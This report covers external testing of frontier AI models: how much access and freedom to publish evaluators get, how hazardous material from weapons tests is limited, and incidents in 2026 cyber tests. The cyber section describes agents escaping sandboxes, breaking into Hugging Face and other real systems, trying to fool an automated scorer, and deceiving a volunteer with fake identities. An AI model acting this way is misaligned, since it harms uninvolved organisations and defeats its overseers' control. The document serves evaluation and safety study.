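Both 2026 model tests were shorter than the 20 business days in the Code. Two tests are too few to establish a trend, and other evaluators of the same models may have had more or less time. Government institutes have sometimes received more information than their testing time would suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with scores, known vulnerabilities and details of how the safeguards work.

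METR's work at Anthropic was a different kind of exercise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held roughly 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. At 40 hours a week each over 11 weeks, the staff time comes to about 1,100 hours, more than twice the 480 hours in the invented exercise. METR also had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models.

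This access allowed METR to question one of Anthropic's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could hardly have made this criticism without the company's internal data. Its 10-day test of Opus 5.5 had not addressed Anthropic's thresholds, so time does not fully explain the difference between the two assessments.

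### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model misses dangers that arise earlier in its development. Its example is OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The argument is strongest for models that might act against their developer during training or internal use. If the concern is customers misusing a weapons-capable model, testers still need the version customers will get, but employee-like access would also let them check whether the company's own tests were thorough.

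Anthropic has gone further towards meeting its pledge. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The company withholds model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR's 11-week assessment as separate from this commitment.

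OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will place six people at the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower project than the broad survey it had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope.
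- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will analyse them during training. This looks like the white-box access to a closed model that Charnock and colleagues had not found in January, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that the industry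 has no standards for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but concluded that they fall short of Altman's pledge, partly because none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made similar criticisms. They have their own dispute with the company, but Transluce's description of its access supports them. OpenAI may expand the programme later, and it intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

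Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet extended employee-like access to cover weapons testing. OpenAI's four projects concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but with the lowest of the company's three tiers of access.

### Who may publish, and who owns the data

An evaluator can have excellent access and still not be free to disclose its findings. At Anthropic's first tier of access, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some material. The third tier adds employee-like access. A Reuters report carried by NDTV found that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

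| Arrangement | Who may publish | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and SecureBio | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | Narrow scope, which Anthropic may later expand |
| Anthropic and METR | METR, without approval | Anthropic can redact agreed categories of information |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Apollo | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence |
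| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

The right to redact can matter almost as much as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

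That concern is reasonable, but readers must still trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR was at least allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI, and Transluce will also report which requests for access the company declined. Transluce will send its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, and can appeal to the committee over access or redactions.

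According to thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule prevents a misunderstood conversation from becoming a published finding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that could embarrass it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable.

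Payment and staffing also affect independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. METR took no payment for its 11-week assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Transluce is also unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff. Both companies still choose their evaluators. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, which cannot choose their regulators, and acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

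Transluce's published terms do not say who will own the transcripts and results. In a weapons exercise, the developer and testers should settle this in the contract before testing starts. If only the developer keeps the transcripts, the testers cannot regrade them when someone later disputes a score. If the developer also keeps the testers' questions, it could train future models on them and make the next test look easier than it is. The developer has a good reason to keep hazardous answers on its own systems, but it could let the testers keep the questions and scores and reread the transcripts under supervision.

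### Six weeks in the invented exercise

The developer in the invented exercise sets the following calendar.

| Week | What the experts receive | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, list of safeguards, summary of internal benchmark results | Biologists write tasks, graders practise, and model specialists learn the interfaces |
| 2 | Helpful-only model and release candidate | Biologists make eight attempts, and graders begin scoring |
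| 3 | The same versions | Eight more attempts |
| 4 | The same versions | The last eight attempts |
| 5 | Release candidate for everyone, helpful-only model for the Americans | Experts explore freely |
| 6 | No further access | The developer decides about release |

This is close to AL1. Testing lasts 25 business days, more than the Code's 20, but each expert works on only five of them. Publishing only the 25-day figure would make the exercise sound much larger than it was. The developer keeps both versions unchanged from week 2 to week 4 so that the experts don't end up comparing different models.

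Suppose the graders agree that the helpful-only model gives substantial help in six of its eight attempts. The four attempts with the release candidate in weeks 2 and 3 all fail. At the end of week 3, the model specialists find a way past the release candidate's safeguards, and all four attempts with it in week 4 succeed. The release candidate's total is four out of eight, which meets the threshold, so the developer postpones the release and repairs the safeguards.

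Suppose the developer halves the testing time to two and a half weeks. Preparation still takes the first week, leaving time for 12 attempts, four with each set of tools. Testing ends in the middle of week 3, two and a half business days before the specialists would have made their discovery. The helpful-only model gives substantial help in three of its four attempts, but all four attempts with the release candidate fail. Under its own rules, the developer releases the model with additional classifiers and monitoring.

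The lost finding is that experts can get substantial help from the version the public will use. The extra classifiers might block the experts' method, but nobody would have tested them against it.

Four failures are weak evidence. If the true success rate were one half, four attempts would all fail about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06), and eight would all fail only 0.4 per cent of the time. These calculations assume a constant success rate, but in the full exercise the rate jumped once the specialists knew what to do. Longer testing therefore gives testers time to learn as well as more attempts.

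If the developer had given the model specialists its list of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores in week 1, they might have found the method before the shorter exercise ended. But the developer would have had to trust two outsiders with knowledge of the weak points in its safeguards.

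## Limiting hazardous material in chemical, biological and nuclear tests

Testing a model for weapons capabilities produces questions, answers and sometimes altered models that could help an attacker. Organisers have to protect these as well as the list of known weaknesses in the safeguards. They can limit how much hazardous material they create and who can access it later, but most precautions also make the results a less reliable guide to what the model could do for a real attacker.

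### What a test leaves behind

Good records make a test useful, but they also make its files dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues have testers record each prompt with the model's answer, the type of risk, a severity rating and notes explaining the rating. A raw transcript may contain one correct answer among many wrong ones, and a reader could use an expert's notes to identify it.

| By-product | Who could misuse it | What limits the risk |
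|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer keys | A novice who doesn't know which problems matter | Harmless subjects, and storing keys apart from questions |
| Transcripts | A novice seeking instructions, or an attacker seeking ways past the safeguards | Redaction, and supervised reading on the developer's systems |
| Expert annotations | Someone with some training who can't tell good answers from bad | Separate storage, and sharing scores without the reasons |
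| Models altered to be more capable or less guarded | Anyone who gets a copy | Keeping the weights on the developer's servers, and early deletion |
| Novel designs | A skilled group with a laboratory | Not ranking, refining or making them |
| Physical products of laboratory work | Someone with access to the laboratory; an accident could also cause harm | Harmless organisms, containment, stock checks and destruction |

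An altered model is probably the most dangerous item a test can leave on a computer, because it can answer questions the testers never asked, whereas a transcript contains only the answers they obtained.

Transcripts are harder to control because there are so many of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in which 77 people had access to language models and sent an average of 23 prompts each per day. If all of them had attended all 39 sessions, they would have sent about 69,000 prompts, producing too many answers to redact carefully by hand.

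OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand testers' prompts for the image generator DALL-E 3 into a larger set for automated evaluations. The same technique would turn a few dozen sensitive weapons questions into thousands.

Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed transcripts could reveal information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. They suggest that companies redact sensitive details that aren't central to the result and restrict the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security. Redaction is difficult in weapons tests because the sensitive detail is often what made the answer worrying.

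### Proxy tasks

Testers can avoid much of the hazardous material by setting harmless tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI could help people develop weapons risk accidentally breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so they often use "benign proxy tasks", such as making medicines or growing low-risk bacteria.

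Proxy tasks vary in how closely they resemble the dangerous task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a distant one. Researchers can't directly test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI, but they can test whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam about part of the process. Such an exam produces little hazardous material, but it can't show whether the person could do the work.

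In a trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in summer 2025 attempting five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a virus that laboratories commonly use to deliver genes and that is not known to cause disease. They worked in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the second lowest of four containment levels, and received safety training but no scientific instructions. The organisers randomly assigned some participants to use language models and the internet, and the others to use the internet alone.

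This design let the researchers watch novices struggle with real equipment without giving anyone a dangerous pathogen. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list, which made the proxy easier than the real task, since a real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials, probably in secret. The participants also had to stop after eight weeks, which made the proxy harder, since an attacker might not have to. It is therefore unclear whether the result would overstate or understate what a real attacker could do.

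The choice of organism can also affect the comparison with internet search. If scientists have published more practical advice about a harmless organism than about a dangerous one, people with only a search engine will do better on the proxy task than on the real one. The model will then appear less helpful than it would be to an attacker.

Written proxies also become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, though the harder ones still do. Even a high score may not mean that a model helps people in the laboratory. In the 2025 trial, models that had outperformed experts on written tests did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the main tasks.

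*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a way to check whether a proxy is good enough. Researchers would describe each task along several dimensions and calculate how similar any two tasks are. They would then test whether performance on the proxy predicts performance on other tasks within a set range of similarity. The paper suggests requiring an R² above 0.25 on data not used to build the prediction. Researchers would apply the result to more distant tasks, including the dangerous one, only after the proxy passed this check.

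R² is the share of the variation in results that the prediction explains, so a proxy could pass while leaving nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained. That might be enough to choose which models need closer study, but it is weak support for a release decision. Researchers would also have to run the check on harmless tasks, and would still be assuming that the dimensions they measured include whatever makes the dangerous task difficult.

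Developers can partly compensate for a proxy test's flaws by setting the pass mark so that a model triggers the alarm some distance before it reaches the capability threshold, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes. This margin helps if the proxy is slightly too hard, but not if it leaves out the step at which most attackers would fail.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Before the release, it tried to find out how dangerous someone could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and not to refuse requests.

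The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data on the relevant subjects and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own most effective training methods. On average, the altered models scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its High threshold. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

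OpenAI did not release the altered models and described their training only in broad terms, so other researchers can follow the reasoning but can't rerun the study on the same models.

Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. They used fairly limited training data, attached only simple tools to the model, and didn't restore material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But the comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the model's relative danger, because OpenAI didn't give the other models the same dangerous training and so underestimated their worst case.

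The study used a worst-case version of the model, but most of the tests were harmless proxies for dangerous tasks. For one of them, scientists wrote down laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online, then introduced mistakes for the model to diagnose. This tests practical knowledge that a model is unlikely to have memorised, and the answers are of little use to an attacker.

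Harmless proxy tests can measure capability well but may show nothing about safeguards, because a model has no reason to refuse a harmless question. Only one of the four in-house biology tests led the original gpt-oss to refuse a substantial share of questions. Organisers who want to test refusals need some requests that look dangerous, but they can record only whether the model refused and discard the text of any answer.

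### Splitting, storing and deleting

When organisers can't replace every dangerous step with a harmless one, they can divide the steps so that no single tester or file has the whole procedure. Someone who steals one file then gets only part of what an attack would require.

Splitting the task among testers also hides whether the model can fit the steps together, which is one of the abilities the organisers most want to measure. Eight correct answers may not make a workable plan, because the product of one step may not suit the next. Testers who see only their own steps can't notice this and may overestimate the model. They may also underestimate it, because the model can't use what it learned about the earlier steps. Someone therefore has to judge the whole plan, and that person's notes and computer become the most sensitive in the exercise. For nuclear tests and some biological ones, the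 judge may need to work in a classified environment.

*DANGERLENS* (2026), a paper on finding hazardous knowledge inside AI models, recommends storing hazardous material with access controls, logging, retention procedures and institutional review. Its raw prompts and answers remain under controlled access, and it offers overall results and records of where the data came from as the main evidence for other researchers to check. An outsider can use these to verify the arithmetic but not whether a grader was right to call an answer usable. Letting one or two independent scientists read a random sample under supervision would provide a partial check on the grading.

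Logging access to hazardous material is the least burdensome control, but it could make testers more cautious if they think the developer will judge them by what they open. Organisers should therefore explain beforehand how they will use the logs. A log should record who opened a file and when, but not copy its contents, which would create another record of the hazardous material.

Deletion is the surest protection because it is permanent, but for the same reason it reduces the tests' validity the most. If the developer deletes the answers, nobody can regrade them later with a better marking scheme. The prompts stay useful for longer because developers turn some of them into evaluations for later models. A sensible schedule would keep the questions and scores for years, the answers until the release decision is final, and an altered model only as long as someone still needs to run it. The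 schedule must also cover backups. People can nearly always find a reason to keep a file they already have, so organisers should agree on the schedule before testing begins.

### Reviewing laboratory work and deciding when to stop

Moving a test from a computer to a laboratory adds the risk of an accident, and of someone taking a physical sample. The organisers should therefore need approval from biosafety and security reviewers who don't work for the product team and can refuse permission. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that national AI institutes let researchers register sensitive studies privately and have independent experts review the methods before anyone collects data.

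Reviewers will tend to approve tests with familiar, harmless organisms and reject tests of new designs. That is their job, but it means nobody will know whether the model's most original suggestions work. Evaluators have to rely on expert opinion instead of an experiment, and that opinion is least reliable for ideas no expert has seen before.

A well-known case that predates current language models shows how quickly a test can generate hazardous material. Organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to talk about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company set its software to look for toxic molecules. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 candidates, including known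 chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, who led the work, wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They decided not to narrow the list by computer or test any of the substances. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) confirms that nobody made any of the molecules as part of the exercise. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, the 2022 account by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, charts the molecules as a group. It recommends that developers offer such models through a public interface and provide code and data on request, to better control how people use them.

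Urbina and Ekins stopped at a sensible point, but they had already generated the list of molecules. They had never considered the possibility of misuse before the invitation, so they had little experience in setting limits. Capping the number of molecules, or saving the predicted toxicities without the structures, would have supported nearly the same conclusion and left much less hazardous information to protect.

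A stopping rule should state in advance which findings end a line of testing, whom the tester must call and what happens to the material. Testing could reasonably stop when an answer is good enough to settle the decision the test was meant to inform, or when an answer would be hazardous outside the test, whether or not it settles that decision.

Stopping a test at the first dangerous answer can distort the estimated success rate. Suppose a model gives such an answer 20 per cent of the time. If testers estimate the rate as one divided by the number of attempts, their estimate will average about 40 per cent (−*p* ln *p*/(1 − *p*), with *p* = 0.2). They could remove this bias by continuing until the second success and dividing one by the number of attempts minus one, but this would produce another dangerous answer. If they stop at the first success, they should report that rule along with the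 number of attempts, so that readers don't mistake the figure for an ordinary success rate.

### How far to push

People who favour taking these tests further argue that if the developer doesn't find a danger, someone else will find it after release. In 2023, Anthropic said the early signs of risk in its biology project left time to act before the risks became acute. The testing also led to protections, including training changes that reduced harmful answers. A test that stops early is poor evidence of safety, since *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability.

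An incomplete demonstration can also lead people to overreact. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought new restrictions on drug-discovery AI might be premature until someone had shown that it could readily help people develop weapons.

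The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe took the opposite view of the same case. He said that once the researchers could demonstrate a potential threat, they were obliged not to push it further. Going further would have required them to make and test new poisons, which would have created the danger they were warning about. The government officials they briefed could act on the warning without a complete demonstration.

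Even a complete set of answers from a model would leave much uncertainty about whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path. Testers can't safely carry out all the later steps, so at some point they still have to rely on judgement.

Much of the disagreement is about whether another test result could change what the developer does. For a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, it often can't, because the developer can assume the worst and add protections anyway. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists several that work after release, such as monitoring and widening access in stages. These are imperfect, and the Forum notes that monitoring becomes harder as more people get access.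 But a developer that has underestimated a hosted model's capabilities can still tighten the protections or withdraw the model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these options. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards. RAND researchers found in 2026 that several open-weight models were about as capable as frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. A developer that assumed the worst would therefore have to withhold the model, so it has much more to gain from testing whether that assumption is true.

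An altered version of an open-weight model also adds less danger than an altered version of a hosted one if the developer releases the weights, because capable outsiders could then make something similar. If the test results lead the developer to keep the weights private, the altered version becomes one of the most hazardous things the developer owns and should be deleted promptly.

Few developers of open-weight models do this kind of testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one followed all four approaches the paper proposes, and most followed none.

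Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with existing open-weight models, since a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could eventually bring open-weight models to the High or Critical level. A developer might use such a comparison to argue that testing is unnecessary because equally capable open-weight models are already available. OpenAI gave the comparison extra weight for gpt-oss because the company could do so little after release.

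OpenAI's study suggests that a reasonable compromise for open-weight models is to draw out as much of the model's capability as possible while keeping most of the tasks harmless. A developer could then reserve the few hazardous tasks for cases where the result would determine whether it releases the weights. For a hosted model, it makes more sense to stop testing as soon as the evidence justifies the stronger safeguards.

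### A harmless organism for the invented exercise

The experts in the invented exercise have divided the planning into eight main steps, so help with "most" steps means at least five. To avoid producing a plan for the real threat, the biologists write their tasks about a harmless organism that requires similar laboratory skills. Six of the steps have a close harmless equivalent. The specialists in past weapons programmes warn that good answers to the other two would be the most hazardous material in the exercise. The developer leaves out those two steps and counts help as substantial if it is correct and usable for at least four of the remaining six.

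The graders find that the helpful-only model gave usable help with 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 steps in eight attempts. Six attempts meet the revised standard, but the number that would have met the original standard depends on the two missing steps.

| Missing steps the model could help with | Attempts with help on at least five of eight steps | Threshold of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | Not met |
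| One | 6 | Met |
| Both | 7 | Met |

The developer could find out whether the model would help with the two untested steps by asking it about them. But before testing began, the developer had decided to assume that the model would help with any step left out of the tests. It therefore adds the extra classifiers and monitoring without generating the hazardous answers. At worst, the extra protections are unnecessary and inconvenience some legitimate biologists.

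The release candidate's safeguards would normally let through questions about a harmless organism, so the developer sets the classifiers to treat this organism as dangerous during the test. The experts are then testing a slightly different system from the one the public will use, and the rule for the harmless organism might be stricter or looser than the rules for real threats. As a check, the model specialists send 40 requests about the real threat to the version with its normal settings. The system records whether the model refused each one and discards the answers.

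The developer had planned to delete the answers and its test copy of the helpful-only model a month after the release decision. But the experts got past the release candidate's safeguards, so the developer has to repair the safeguards and test again. It keeps the answers until the repaired version passes, and removes the experts' access to the helpful-only model in the meantime.

If the developer had planned to publish the weights, it could not have relied on classifiers and monitoring to make up for its uncertainty about the two missing steps. Its only options would have been to release the model or keep it private, so testing those steps might have been worth the risk, preferably in a government laboratory that already handles hazardous material.

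## Keeping cyber tests away from real systems

A cyber test can cause harm while it is still running. The model works as an agent, running commands and using software over many steps by itself, and its task is to break into something. If the organisers have connected the test to the wrong network, the model can break into a real company's computers before anyone reads a transcript. In a biology test, someone would still have to follow a dangerous answer in a laboratory before it could hurt anyone.

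Organisers deliberately create some of the risk by turning off the classifiers that would stop ordinary users from launching attacks, so that they can measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that cyber evaluations reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Even a model that strays outside a test only once in 1,000 runs will therefore almost certainly do so eventually.

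In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AISI all disclosed that agents had acted against real systems during cyber tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct connection to the internet, but the agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service and reached the internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

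OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them separate from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents already had a way to cheat that would have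 earned full marks, but they wrongly expected the scorer to reject it.

Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, joined them under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read closely, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' reasoning.

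The investigators did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so this timeline relies on the company's own account. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym runs, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the package service. They took it offline and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

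Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI's staff traced an alert on 19 July to the agents and began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they linked the agents to the attack and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

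### Open connections at a contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six used test environments from Irregular, a contractor that builds and runs cyber evaluations.

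The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find hidden information on a simulated network. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published malware that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then identified the target as real and stopped.

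Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It identified the three incidents on 24 July, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. At first it could reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office objected that the incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the July search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

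Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later revised this view after restarting the models from points in the original runs and changing the evidence they were given. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. The research model, which had stopped by itself in July's account, continued the attack in most of the repeated runs. Organisers therefore can't count on a model to notice that a test has gone wrong.

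Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from a misconfigured environment. One model had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had paused the evaluations and that those affected had been notified. It also reported that other developers, which it did not name, had related incidents in the same environment.

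### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but acknowledged that some of the actions came close to causing it.

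Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds (21 per cent), compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent) and none of the 44 with the other five models. These are rough estimates of how the models differ, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

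The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI told GitHub, where much of this had happened, before publishing its report, and worked with GitHub to notify users. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI's technical report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. Those faults can't fully explain the behaviour, since agents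 sometimes went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

### Isolation, responsibility and detection

| Test | Internet access | How the tester found out | Time from first intrusion or unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | An internal alert, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face |
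| Anthropic, with Irregular | Open by mistake | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about 7 months |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Open by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI | Not given |
| AISI | Open on purpose | General security monitoring | 3 days |

OpenAI and Irregular both believed their test environments were isolated, but the isolation failed for different reasons. Irregular's environment had an open connection, which someone could have found by trying to load a web page from inside the test. The same check would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox but whose isolation failed because of flaws that nobody knew about. A simple connection test is therefore essential, but it isn't enough for a model that is good at finding new flaws.

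In Anthropic's tests with Irregular, one company wrote the instructions and the other supplied the environment, so each could easily assume that the other had checked the connection. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have tested the internet paths, watched the runs live and read the logs more thoroughly, and says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. That is a sensible rule for any developer, because a contractor that serves several developers can repeat the same mistake for each.

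Detection was late in every case, partly because nobody was watching the tests themselves. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these evaluations. Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. AISI was the fastest to detect a problem, but its alert came from general network security.

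### Live internet or full simulation

A live connection gives an agent real tools, current documentation, services that behave in ways no designer planned, and contact with people who can respond. In its July test, AISI saw an agent try to deceive a real person without being told to for the first time. But AISI had not set out to test this, and the person, a volunteer, had not agreed to take part in the test.

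In a full simulation, the organisers build every target and every outside service, so they can let an attack run to the end and count how often it succeeds. Anthropic used simulations to study a model it had deliberately trained on tasks that allowed cheating. Another language model generated the response to every command. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems, behaviour that nobody could responsibly have tested on the live internet.

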